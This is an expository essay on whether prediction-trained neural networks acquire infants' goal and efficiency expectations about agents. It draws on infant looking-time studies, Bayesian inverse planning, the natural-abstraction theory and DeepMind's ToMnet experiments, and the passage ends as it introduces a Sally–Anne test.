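# Do machine learning models acquire infant-like expectations about agents from prediction?

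## What infants expect of agents and how it is measured

Before their first birthday, human infants expect agents to pursue particular objects and to reach them efficiently. An agent here is something whose behaviour is well explained by a goal, given what the agent can do. Suppose an infant watches a small shape on a screen move to the same one of two objects eight times in a row, and the objects then swap places. The infant expects the shape to go to the same object in its new place. The question is whether a machine learning model trained only to predict what comes next would form the same expectation. If very different learners form it, that is some evidence that "agent" is a natural abstraction, a concept that many learners would form because it summarises real structure in the world.

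The shape and its two objects come from the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), a test suite that both infants and machines can take. Its tasks adapt older infant experiments on two expectations. Goal expectation means expecting an agent to approach the same object again, even when that object has moved. Efficiency expectation means expecting an agent to take the available route to its goal that requires the least effort.

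### Reading an expectation from looking time

Infants cannot report what they expect, so psychologists measure how long infants look at different events. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace the method to a dispute about hidden objects. Jean Piaget had noticed that babies under eight or nine months do not search for a toy they have just seen someone hide, and concluded that they cannot represent an object they do not see. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and colleagues tried a test that required no searching. They showed babies of five and a half months a screen that rotated through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the babies' interest declined. Then they placed a box in the screen's path. The screen either stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the hidden box, or rotated through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were no longer there. The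 babies looked longer at the full rotation, but this difference disappeared when the experimenters placed the box outside the screen's path.

Tests about agents follow a similar procedure. The infant first watches familiarisation trials that show how the agent behaves. Some laboratories fix the number of trials, while others continue until looking drops to a set level, a procedure called habituation. The experimenter then shows two outcomes, one that fits the principle under study and one that breaks it, and varies their order from infant to infant. Each trial runs until the infant looks away, usually for two seconds, or until a time limit. If infants as a group look longer at the outcome that breaks the principle, and control conditions rule out simpler explanations, the researchers conclude that the infants had the expectation. This comparison of surprise at two outcomes is called violation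 of expectation.

Infants also look longer at anything visually new, which could confound the comparison. Experimenters therefore often make the unexpected outcome look *more* like familiarisation than the expected one does. In the scene with the swapped objects, the unexpected outcome shows the shape taking its usual path to its usual place, where the other object now sits. The expected outcome shows it taking a new path to a new place. An observer who has registered only paths and places should be more surprised by the expected outcome, while one who expects the shape to pursue the same object should be more surprised by the unexpected one. The design is just as useful for testing models, because a model that has only memorised the motion will tend to fail in a recognisable way, by showing more surprise at the expected outcome. Equal surprise at both outcomes is harder to interpret, because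 the observer may have no expectation or may find the two equally likely.

*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of physical and psychological reasoning, with 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected outcome than at the expected one. They also looked about 1.7 seconds longer at the expected outcome, which was visually new, than at the last familiarisation trial. The two responses varied independently. Infants who lost interest faster during habituation reacted more strongly to visual novelty afterwards, but no more strongly to violations, which is hard to explain if the two responses are the same. These findings count against critics' long-held suspicion that results of this kind come from small, noisy samples or from visual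 novelty.

The effect is small, at 0.29 standard deviations. One check for publication bias suggested that weak results were missing from the literature, but another did not. Corrections lowered the estimate to 0.17 or 0.23, still reliably above zero. This seems to mostly answer the objection that the effect is noise, at least for groups of infants. Researchers disagree more about what longer looking means. Paulus (2022) argues that the method rests on too many questionable assumptions and that infant psychologists should abandon it. Margoni and colleagues, including Baillargeon, defend the method but accept that longer looking cannot establish that infants have an expectation until researchers have examined lower-level explanations case by case.

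### A reach for a toy and a needless jump

Research on infants' expectations about goals began with an experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998. Infants watched an actor reach repeatedly for one of two toys, a bear or a ball, that sat side by side. Woodward then switched the toys' positions, and the actor reached sometimes along a new path for the same toy and sometimes along the old path for the other toy. Nine-month-olds and six-month-olds looked longer when she reached for the other toy, and five-month-olds showed a weaker version of this pattern. When an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toys instead, nine-month-olds did not look longer when it switched to the other toy, so the effect did not come simply from seeing one toy singled out.

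*Psychological Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) reviews later variations that narrowed the interpretation. If only one toy is present during familiarisation and the second arrives at test, infants look equally at both outcomes. Reaching for the only toy available is not evidence of a preference, and infants seem not to treat it as such. But if the actor has consistently chosen one toy over another, infants expect her to keep choosing it even when a new toy replaces the rejected one.

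In the founding experiment on efficiency, *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) habituated twelve-month-olds to an animation of a small circle that jumped over a barrier and came to rest against a large circle. They then removed the barrier. In one test event the small circle went straight to the large one, and in the other it jumped as before. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already watched it many times.

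Infants in the control group saw the same jump during habituation, but with no barrier in the way, so the detour was pointless from the start. At test they looked equally long at the straight path and the jump. A general liking for jumps, or a dislike of straight lines, would have shown up in both groups. The expectation therefore depended on whether the earlier detour had made sense. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, reported that nine-month-olds also expect the direct route once the obstacle has gone.

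It is less clear what infants attribute to the circle. The original paper credited them with the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behaviour by the beliefs and desires of a rational agent. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, thought this far too generous. In their view, infants attribute a goal to the circle and assume that anything with a goal can adjust its movements when circumstances change. They took the choice of the shortest path as a sign of motor competence, and thought that calling it rational added nothing. They also pointed out that if infants could attribute intentions only to rational things, they could never see an agent as irrational.

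Csibra and Gergely, who had both worked on the original study, then proposed a more modest interpretation. One can explain why the chicken crossed the road by saying "to get to the other side" or "it wanted to be on the other side", and only the second answer mentions a mental state. They argued that infants begin with explanations of the first kind, which relate an action, the state it brings about, and the physical constraints on it. The outcome explains the action if the action is the most sensible one available under those constraints. When the constraints change, the same rule gives a new prediction, so an infant can expect the circle to take a straight path it has never taken. They conceded that their data could not rule out that infants attribute desires. Still, under their proposal, infant-like expectations would require much less of a machine, since a predictor could form them by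 tracking outcomes, obstacles and routes, without representing beliefs.

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's film of moving shapes, described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), inspired the look of many later displays. They made the film, which lasts about two and a half minutes, by moving cardboard cut-outs a little at a time under a camera. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduates to write down what happened, and 33 described the actions of living beings, usually people and in two cases birds. The other kept almost entirely to geometry but was calling the large triangle "he" by the end. The study tested only adults, but it showed that motion alone, without faces or limbs, is enough to make people see goals. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) found in *Commonsense psychology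 in human infants and machines* that eleven-month-olds show both the goal and the efficiency expectation with displays of this kind. Simple shapes are also practical for training neural networks, which requires thousands of videos, because a computer can generate them.

### Where the expectations come from

Developmental psychologists disagree about where these expectations come from. Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with core knowledge, a small set of evolved abstract concepts. Stojnić and colleagues list the concepts about agents as causal efficacy, efficiency, goal-directedness and perceptual access, which in Spelke's view form a single system.

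Baillargeon and colleagues also hold that infants are born equipped to reason about agents, but they emphasise mental states. In their view, infants infer what an agent wants and knows, then expect the agent to act rationally on it. Expectations of efficiency and consistency (acting in line with one's preferences) follow from this assumption of rationality. Some of their best evidence comes from an experiment in which two identical toys took equal physical effort to reach. An agent watched someone put a transparent cover over one toy and an opaque cover over the other, while a small screen kept the infants from seeing either toy. Infants expected the agent to reach for the toy she could see, which is difficult to explain by distances and obstacles alone. However, the infants were sixteen months old, so the result may reflect an ability that younger infants lack.

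Woodward argues that infants come to understand reaching as goal-directed mainly by reaching for things themselves. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet grasp objects, look equally long at both outcomes in her experiment. But after wearing "sticky mittens", which are covered in Velcro and let them pick up toys by swiping at them, they look longer when the actor reaches for the new toy.

Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, raise two difficulties for this account. One is that it takes for granted that infants understand their own goals. The other is that infants form expectations about actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a barrier. They suggest instead that three-month-olds already see reaching as goal-directed and simply have no view about whether the goal is an object or a place. Woodward's familiarisation trials cannot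 settle that for them, because the actor always reaches for the same toy *and* to the same spot. In the language of probability, the odds after watching are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence:

P(object | reaches) / P(place | reaches) = [P(reaches | object) / P(reaches | place)] × [P(object) / P(place)]

Both hypotheses predict the same reaches, so the first factor on the right is about 1, and the infant's odds at test are about the same as before it saw the reaches. An older infant who passes must therefore already have thought that objects were the more likely goals.

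The experiments fit this reading. After seeing ambiguous reaches, 20 three-month-olds looked for 22.00 seconds on average when the actor reached for the other object and 22.02 seconds when she reached to the other place. When the actor instead reached for the same object in different places during habituation, infants of the same age learned that her goal was the object. When she kept reaching to one place, whichever object was there, they learned that her goal was the place. They showed no such learning from passive movements. Spelke is an author of this work and hardly neutral, and the sticky-mittens result still needs explaining. Woo and colleagues propose that the mittens teach infants that touching an object has an effect on it. If so, the training is useful but is not the source of the idea of a goal.

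If a model trained only on videos acquired the goal expectation, that would show that a learner can acquire it without acting. It would not show that human infants acquire it that way, or refute core knowledge, since evolution might have built into infants what a network learns from far more data.

### Training by prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one on video, a programmer feeds it the frames so far and has it output a guess at the next frame, pixel by pixel. The program then compares the guess with the frame that actually followed. A common measure of the error is the mean squared difference over all *N* pixels:

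error = (1/*N*) Σ (predicted pixel − actual pixel)²

For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower this error, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The guesses improve over many thousands of clips. The only training signal is the next frame; nobody labels the shapes as agents or tells the network what their goals are. A generic predictor is a model trained like this, whether on frames, features, moves or words, with no built-in notion of agents or goals.

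At test, the weights stay fixed and the prediction error serves as a surprise score, the counterpart of an infant's looking time. Stojnić and colleagues gave their models the familiarisation videos and the current test frame, computed the error on each frame that followed, and used the largest error in each outcome as the score. A model that has the goal expectation should score higher when the agent goes to the wrong object.

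A model's expectation about where the agent will go affects that number. Suppose the agent is at a fork in its path, and let *a* be the next frame if it steps towards its usual object and *b* the next frame if it steps towards the other. If the model has learned that *a* follows with probability *p*, the guess that minimises its expected squared error is the blend *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which shows a faint agent in both positions. The error is then (1 − *p*)²*D* if the agent goes to its usual object and *p*²*D* if it goes to the other, where *D* is the mean squared difference between the two frames. With *p* at 0.8, a step towards the other object produces sixteen times the error of a step towards the usual one, and with *p* at 0.5 the errors are equal. Once the agent has set off, its direction is clear and the following frames are easier to predict, which is a good reason to score the worst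 frame instead of the average.

In real scores, pixel error also rises with anything else that is hard to draw, such as an unusual route or a large object that changes position, so the tests compare closely matched pairs of videos. The calculation also does not explain where *p* comes from. In the scene with the swapped objects, as in Woodward's experiment, the familiarisation trials are about as consistent with a preference for a place as with a preference for an object, so a model can favour the object only if its earlier training leads it to.

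## When good prediction should require representing a goal

Training on prediction could in principle lead a model to favour the object. To minimise its errors, a predictor has to take account of the hidden causes of its observations, and an agent's goal is one of those causes. Statisticians call a hidden quantity that explains regularities in the observations a latent variable.

### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

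Coin tosses are the simplest case. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks on sequences of 100 tosses. Each sequence came from a coin with its own bias, anywhere from always tails to always heads, which was not given to the network. To predict the next toss well, the network had to use the earlier tosses as evidence about the coin. If every bias is equally common, the best probability to assign to heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight heads in a row raise it from 0.5 to 0.9.

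The same reasoning covers any hidden cause:

P(next | past) = Σ P(next | past, cause) × P(cause | past)

The sum is over all possible causes. The last factor is the posterior, the probability of a cause given what has happened so far. It is proportional to P(past | cause) × P(cause), where the prior, P(cause), is how often that cause occurs in the training data.

Training can push a network towards this formula without anyone programming it in. Suppose training penalises the network by −log *p* when it assigned probability *p* to what then happened. The network's average penalty is the lowest possible without knowing the cause, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the network's probabilities and the true ones. The divergence is zero only if the two agree, so lowering the penalty moves the network towards the formula. Much the same holds for squared pixel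 error, because the blend of frames that minimises it depends on the same probabilities.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) set out an early version of this argument. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) then compared trained networks with ideal solutions on simple tasks. The networks behaved like the ideal solutions and had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other.

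The argument holds only if some setting of the network's weights produces the ideal predictions and training finds that setting. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) states both conditions explicitly. Neither is guaranteed for a network that predicts video.

Even when both conditions hold, the result covers only the network's predictions, not its internal representations. An ideal predictor of coin tosses needs only the number of heads and the number of tosses. These counts contain everything the sequence reveals about the coin's bias, but a network can keep them without separately estimating the bias. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved a stronger result for one method that predicts features of its input instead of pixels. The method recovers the world's latent variables in linear form, but the guarantee requires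 variables that follow a bell curve and change by fixed rules plus random noise. An agent's goal is usually one of a few options and stays the same for a while, so the proof gives little reason to expect a clean goal variable. Experiments can test whether networks form one anyway. For example, *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes simple classifiers trained to read hidden subgoals from a network's internal activity.

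### Working back from a path to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, applied the same reasoning to agents. In their account, an observer works out what a sensible agent would do for each goal it might have, then asks which goal makes the observed actions most sensible:

P(goal | actions, scene) ∝ P(actions | goal, scene) × P(goal | scene)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To predict the agent's next move, the observer averages the predictions for the different goals, weighted by this posterior.

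The first factor on the right requires some theory of how agents act. Baker and colleagues assumed that agents usually, but not always, choose the cheapest option. For whole paths, one can write this noisy-rational rule as

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost might be the length of the path, and β measures how reliably the agent avoids unnecessary cost. An agent with β = 0 picks a path at random, while one with a very large β almost always takes the lowest-cost path.

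Suppose the small circle in the animation by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues can reach the large circle directly with 6 units of effort, or by jumping with 10. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the direct path are exp(−6)/exp(−10) = exp(4), or about 55 to 1. If a barrier blocks the direct path, the observer expects the jump, but once the barrier is gone, the observer expects the direct path again.

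The rule can also account for the control group, who watched pointless jumps first and then looked equally long at both test events. Suppose an observer initially thinks the circle is equally likely to be efficient (β = 1) or careless (β = 0). A pointless jump has a probability of 0.018 if the circle is efficient and 0.5 if it is careless. After one such jump, the observer gives efficiency a probability of about 0.03 and the direct path a probability of 0.52, and so barely expects one path over the other.

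Inferring goals from actions is uncertain, though, and Baker and colleagues stress that it requires strong prior knowledge. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world. An agent that takes a detour may want something along the way, or it may wrongly believe that something blocks the direct path.

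### An object or a place

In the scene with the swapped objects, which hypothesis the observer favours depends entirely on its prior. Suppose object A is on the left in all eight familiarisation trials and the agent goes to it every time. The observer considers two hypotheses, "wants object A" and "wants the left side". Allowing for an occasional slip, the agent's choice has a probability of 0.95 on each trial under either hypothesis. All eight choices then have a probability of 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, under both, so the trials do not change the hypotheses' relative weight.

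An agent that chose at random would make the same eight choices with a probability of only 0.004, so this one almost certainly has a preference, but the observer can't tell from the trials what the preference is for.

Now the objects swap places. If the observer started with a weight of 0.8 on the object and 0.2 on the place, then

P(agent goes to A) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

One can measure surprise at an event in bits, as −log₂ of the event's probability. The observer's surprise is 0.38 bits if the agent goes to A and 2.12 bits if it goes to B, which matches the infants' pattern. After reasoning just as correctly from the same eight trials, an observer who started with a weight of 0.2 on the object would have these values reversed, and one who started at 0.5 would have 1 bit of surprise either way.

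A predictor can get such a prior only from its training data or from its architecture, the way its designers arranged its computations. Training data can supply the prior if objects sometimes move. When A moves to the right and the agent follows it, that single trial multiplies the odds that the agent is pursuing the object by 0.95/0.05, or 19. From thousands of videos of different agents, a predictor could learn that agents generally pursue objects, and then apply this to an agent it has never seen.

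If objects never move during training, the hypothesis that an agent's goal is a particular object and the hypothesis that its goal is a particular place make the same predictions on every training video. A network that has learned either one will have the same training error, so only the architecture can favour one over the other. For example, an architecture that breaks a scene down into objects might favour the object hypothesis, while one that processes the image square by square might favour the place hypothesis.

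Familiarisation trials at test cannot always make up for what was missing from training. Genewein and colleagues note that an ideal predictor gives no weight to a cause that was absent from its training, so later evidence cannot lead it to predict as if that cause were at work. This matters when the new cause requires a substantially different kind of behaviour. For example, an agent that follows objects might pose this problem for a network that has seen only agents returning to places. A coin whose exact bias is new does not, provided training included coins with similar biases.

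### Whether a goal is a natural abstraction

John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the critique *Abstractions are not Natural* summarises as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on the same compact summaries of what matters for prediction. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives mathematical conditions under which something like this must happen.

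Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

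A standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Measuring any one chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact state of one chunk gives no further information about the state of a distant one.

Suppose two people make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but each uses their own latent variable to explain how the two are connected. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if the first person's variable is natural, anyone who knows the second person's variable can work out the first person's. This is because a natural latent can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so X₁ and X₂ share that information, and any variable that mediates between them must carry it. They also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee.

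An agent's goal can come close to meeting both conditions. Let the agent want either A or B, with equal probability, and let the two objects change places from trial to trial, so that nobody could mistake a preference for an object for a preference for a side. Given the goal, the trials are independent, which satisfies mediation. A single trial does not quite satisfy redundancy, because the 5% chance of a slip leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the goal out of the original 1 bit. Wentworth and Lorell suggest grouping observations in such cases, as when one treats 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as two batches of 500. If X₁ is the first four trials and X₂ the last four, each half leaves only about 0.02 bits. (Real agents are messier, since tiredness or habit can also carry over from one half to the other.)

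If A always stays on the left, however, an observer can't tell from either half of the trials whether the agent wants A or the left side. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.8 that the agent wants the object will still have 0.72 bits of uncertainty after any number of trials. So the difference between wanting an object and wanting a place is not a natural latent in such data. Two models could predict the data equally well and still make different predictions about what happens after the swap.

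Even where the theorem applies, it also doesn't guarantee that a model has a concept of the goal. A complete recording of the first four trials mediates between the two halves just as well as the goal does. A model that stores every frame would therefore satisfy the theorem, because one can work out the goal from the frames. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited room to carry information from one part to the other will tend to keep the natural latent and drop the rest, because the natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates. This seems plausible for a network that has to compress a long video into a small memory, but less so for one that can look back at every earlier frame.

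### When the agent description predicts better

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between describing something with and without a goal into a formal test. A device description specifies directly how a system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best action towards it. Both start with a probability of one half, and after watching the system,

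P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The idea comes from Dennett, who contrasted the intentional stance with purely mechanical explanation. Describing a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground does not help, because one would still have to explain why it falls in a parabola. For a program that plays the board game Go, however, the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

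Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices chose each step based on the previous step and the contents of the cell ahead. Agents headed for one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong step. The scores below are −ln P(behaviour | description), so lower is better, and a difference of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

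| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

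The clumsy trip still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach. For the trip with a change of target, Orseau and colleagues had to allow agents to switch goals. With one fixed goal, the agent score would have been 92.1, and the device description would have predicted the path better. Neither description helps predict the random walk, where guessing all four directions with equal probability would have scored 138.6. In another trial, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The device description predicted its path much better than the agent description did, even though the turns could be read as a desire to avoid walls.

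These verdicts depend on which devices the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues note that a broad enough class of devices includes a program that takes any goal and computes the best action. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description, and adds it only once. For a large network with a lot of video to predict, better predictions could justify the added length, and a network that had learned such a program would in effect be using goals.

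### Shortcuts that predict almost as well

Training on prediction does little to make a network represent goals if a simpler rule predicts nearly as well. If the agents in the training videos always go to the nearest object, the rule "go to the nearest object" predicts their choices without tracking what each agent wants. If each scene contains only one object, "take the shortest path to the object" is enough for the efficiency expectation. A model could therefore acquire the efficiency expectation without the goal expectation. The goal expectation is harder to imitate with a simple rule when the training videos show agents with different preferences, because then a model can predict which object an agent will choose only from that agent's past behaviour.

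Baker and colleagues asked 16 people to judge which of three targets a moving dot was heading for. Their best model of these judgments assumed that agents pursue goals fairly efficiently but occasionally change them. A simpler rule, which used only the latest step and took the goal to be whatever the dot had just moved towards, matched people's judgments almost as well. Its correlation with them was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the best model and 0.82 for a model in which the agent has a single unchanging goal.

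The shortcut failed on a few trials that the experimenters had designed to expose it. In these trials, the dot went around a wall even though a gap in the wall offered a shorter route to target B. It then took a step that fitted targets A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The shortcut's ratings for A and B were about equal.

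These correlations measure agreement with people, not success at predicting agents, but in training, too, a shortcut may match a goal-based predictor on nearly all the data and fall behind only in rare cases. In swapped-objects videos, knowing the agent's goal saves about 0.7 bits in predicting which of two equally likely objects it will choose. The agent may make that choice only once per video, while every frame has thousands of pixels to predict. Once the agent has set off, most of what it does next can be predicted from the direction of its movement.

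### What success, failure and disagreement would show

If a generic predictor has a higher prediction error when the agent goes to the other object after the swap, it has done more than memorise places. It might still rely on a shortcut, such as expecting the agent to approach whichever colour it touched last. The result would be stronger evidence that the model represents a goal if it also expected a new agent to have its own preference and, like the infants, formed no expectation when only one object had been available.

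Such a success would show that prediction is enough to produce the expectation, given the right data and architecture. The more the successful learners differ, the more strongly they support the idea that "agent" is a natural abstraction. One network might succeed because its architecture favours objects, but that explanation becomes hard to believe if many networks with different architectures and training data also succeed. A model with goals built in provides no evidence for the idea. A model trained on people's descriptions of behaviour provides weaker evidence than one trained on raw video, since it may have picked up the human concept from the descriptions.

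A network's failure to learn goals in a small artificial world is weak evidence against goals being a natural abstraction, because it could have many other causes. The training videos may never have distinguished objects from places, or a shortcut may have predicted them so well that tracking goals would have barely reduced the error. The network may also have been too small or trained too briefly, and pixel error can obscure an expectation because it also counts details that are hard to draw. All of this could be true even if predicting people and animals in the real world required representing goals. Failure would be much stronger evidence if researchers first showed that tracking goals predicts the training videos themselves clearly better than the best shortcut does, and a large network still did not learn to track them.

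If two architectures trained on the same videos make opposite predictions after the swap, the videos are compatible with both predictions and the difference comes from the architectures. If a single architecture makes opposite predictions after training on different videos, the difference comes from the data. Neither case contradicts Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which applies only to models that make the same predictions. A better test of convergence would take models that predict agents equally well in scenes where objects often change places, and check whether each model keeps a compact record of the goal or recomputes it from stored frames.

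## Networks built to predict other agents

A predictor can hardly learn that agents pursue objects if the objects are in the same places in every training scene. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, avoided this problem by training a network on mazes in which the objects were somewhere new every time. They called it ToMnet, after theory of mind, the ability to attribute desires, beliefs and other mental states to others. ToMnet has to learn from examples how agents behave, whereas inverse planning, as Baker and colleagues used it, assumes that agents usually avoid unnecessary effort. ToMnet's designers did give it a separate place to store what it has learned about each agent, so it is not a generic predictor.

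### The three parts of ToMnet

Each maze is a grid of 11 by 11 cells with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. An agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. If it steps onto an object, it consumes the object and the episode ends. During training, ToMnet receives several past episodes of one agent in different mazes, then predicts what that agent will do when placed in a new maze. The network's input does not include the agent's identity or goals.

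The character net turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together:

e_char = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + … + f(episode n)

This sum is the character embedding, which has two or eight numbers depending on the experiment. The mental-state net takes the character embedding and the current episode so far, and produces 32 numbers for every cell of the maze. It can track things that change within an episode, such as which parts of the maze the agent has already seen.

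The prediction net combines both results with the current layout of the maze. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, a probability for each object that the agent will end up consuming it, and a map of where the agent will spend its time, with the near future counting for more. The training error for one agent is the sum of three terms:

error = −log p(action taken) − Σ log p(outcome for each object) − Σ actual(cell) × log predicted(cell)

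The last term of the loss compares the predicted map with the cells the agent actually visited, using three different weightings of the near future. Training adjusts all three nets together to reduce the total loss, so the character net learns to store information that helps the prediction net.

Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this as meta-learning, or learning to learn. During training, ToMnet's weights come to encode what the agents have in common. The weights then stay fixed, and only the embeddings change when ToMnet receives data about a new agent. In Bayesian terms, the weights supply the prior and the embeddings supply the posterior, as in the coin-toss networks of Genewein and colleagues.

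### From random movers to goal-seekers

The agents in the simplest experiment had no goals. Each one chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities. A parameter α set how much the agents in a population varied their actions. When α was small, each agent nearly always repeated one action. If an agent has taken an action *k* times in *n* observations, the ideal probability that it will take that action next is (*k* + α)/(*n* + 5α). After a single step to the left, the probability of another step left is 0.96 when α is 0.01, but only 0.25 when α is 3.

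Rabinowitz and colleagues trained each network on 1,000 agents from a single population. The networks' predictions came close to this ideal, but were worse for agents from a different population. A network trained on a mixture of populations learned to infer from an agent's behaviour which population the agent came from.

The next agents planned their routes and always took the best one available. Each strongly preferred one of the four objects and received a small penalty for every step. After watching one full episode, ToMnet predicted the agent's next step, the object it would consume and its likely path through a new maze. The predictions resembled the agents' real behaviour, although the researchers describe this match only qualitatively.

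In a harder version, ToMnet was given only a single step from each of up to ten past episodes. Its predictions improved with more steps. With none, it still predicted that an agent would move away from a corner, and would take the only object within reach if walls cut off the others. Much as infants do, it needed evidence of an agent's preference before it predicted that the agent would favor a particular object. But every agent in training was a perfect planner, so the network had no examples from which to learn that some agents waste effort. It probably would not have matched the infants who, after watching pointless jumps, did not expect a direct path.

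When ToMnet's embedding of each agent had only two numbers, agents that preferred the same object ended up close together. The same grouping appeared when the network learned to predict only the next action, so it did not depend on the other training targets, which included the object the agent consumed. This is fairly direct evidence that predicting behaviour can lead a network to represent goals, at least when it has an embedding that can store them.

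A last variation made steps very costly for 20% of the agents, which then generally went to the closest object, whatever it was. An observer now has to ask whether a choice reveals a preference at all. Suppose an agent takes the nearest of the four objects. A greedy agent would always do that, while for any other agent the favourite happens to be nearest about a quarter of the time. The probability that this agent is greedy therefore rises from 0.2 to

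0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

An agent that passes a nearby object to reach a distant one is almost certainly not just taking whatever is closest. After an agent made a long trip to one object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object from anywhere in a new maze. After a short trip, it mostly predicted that the agent would take whatever was close. A rule such as "the agent will go to the colour it touched last" cannot explain this difference. The result resembles the finding that infants did not infer a preference when an actor reached for the only toy present.

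### Agents that learned by trial and error

Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that were themselves neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect rewards. To earn the full reward, an agent had to step on a marked cell, the subgoal, and then consume its preferred object. ToMnet could see the whole maze, but the agents could not. Some were blind and sensed only their own last action and reward. Others saw the 5 by 5 block of cells around them but had no memory, and the rest had the same view and a memory.

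The network was trained on 120 agents and tested on 120 new ones. The table shows its average error on the new agents.

| What ToMnet could use | Next action | Object consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current layout only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Layout and character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Layout and mental-state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Layout and both nets | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
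| Both nets, but another agent's character embedding | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

Guessing at random among the five actions would give an error of about 1.61 for the next action. ToMnet did worse than that when given the wrong agent's embedding, so it relied on the embedding. The character net was especially useful for predicting which object an agent would consume, as expected if the embedding encoded the agent's preference.

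Still, prediction alone did not make the embedding easy to read. ToMnet now needed more than two numbers per agent to predict well, and with eight the researchers struggled to see any structure. They then added an information bottleneck. The character net had to output a bell curve for each agent instead of an exact point, and training penalised it for departing from a standard bell curve:

penalty = β × D(curve for this agent ‖ standard curve)

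Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β rose from 0 to 0.01 during training. Training now penalized the network for storing a fact about an agent, so storing it was worthwhile only if it improved the predictions enough.

Under this pressure, two of the eight dimensions separated the three kinds of agent, two more separated the four preferred objects, and the other four carried no information. The two preference dimensions stayed at their default for blind agents, whose behaviour could not show a preference. The network also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, based on whether they explored the maze by keeping to the wall on their left or their right.

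ToMnet received no labels for any of these differences. The result fits Wentworth and Lorell's informal argument that a system that can carry little information will tend to keep the compact variable that matters for prediction. The preference may still have been present before the bottleneck, since a trained classifier might have detected it even though it was not visible in the researchers' plots.

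The 120 test agents were less novel than they might seem. They came from 30 trained networks, each of which the researchers made into four agents by switching the colours it saw. Those networks had learned the same task by the same method as the training agents, in mazes from the same generator. In defence of the design, any learner has to base its expectations of a new agent on agents it already knows, and infants may be no different. But these results do not show how ToMnet would handle agents with an unfamiliar kind of goal.

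### An object moved out of sight

One experiment did test ToMnet on situations it had not seen in training. It was modelled on the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The experimenter asks a child where Sally will look when she returns. To answer correctly, the child must realise that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket.

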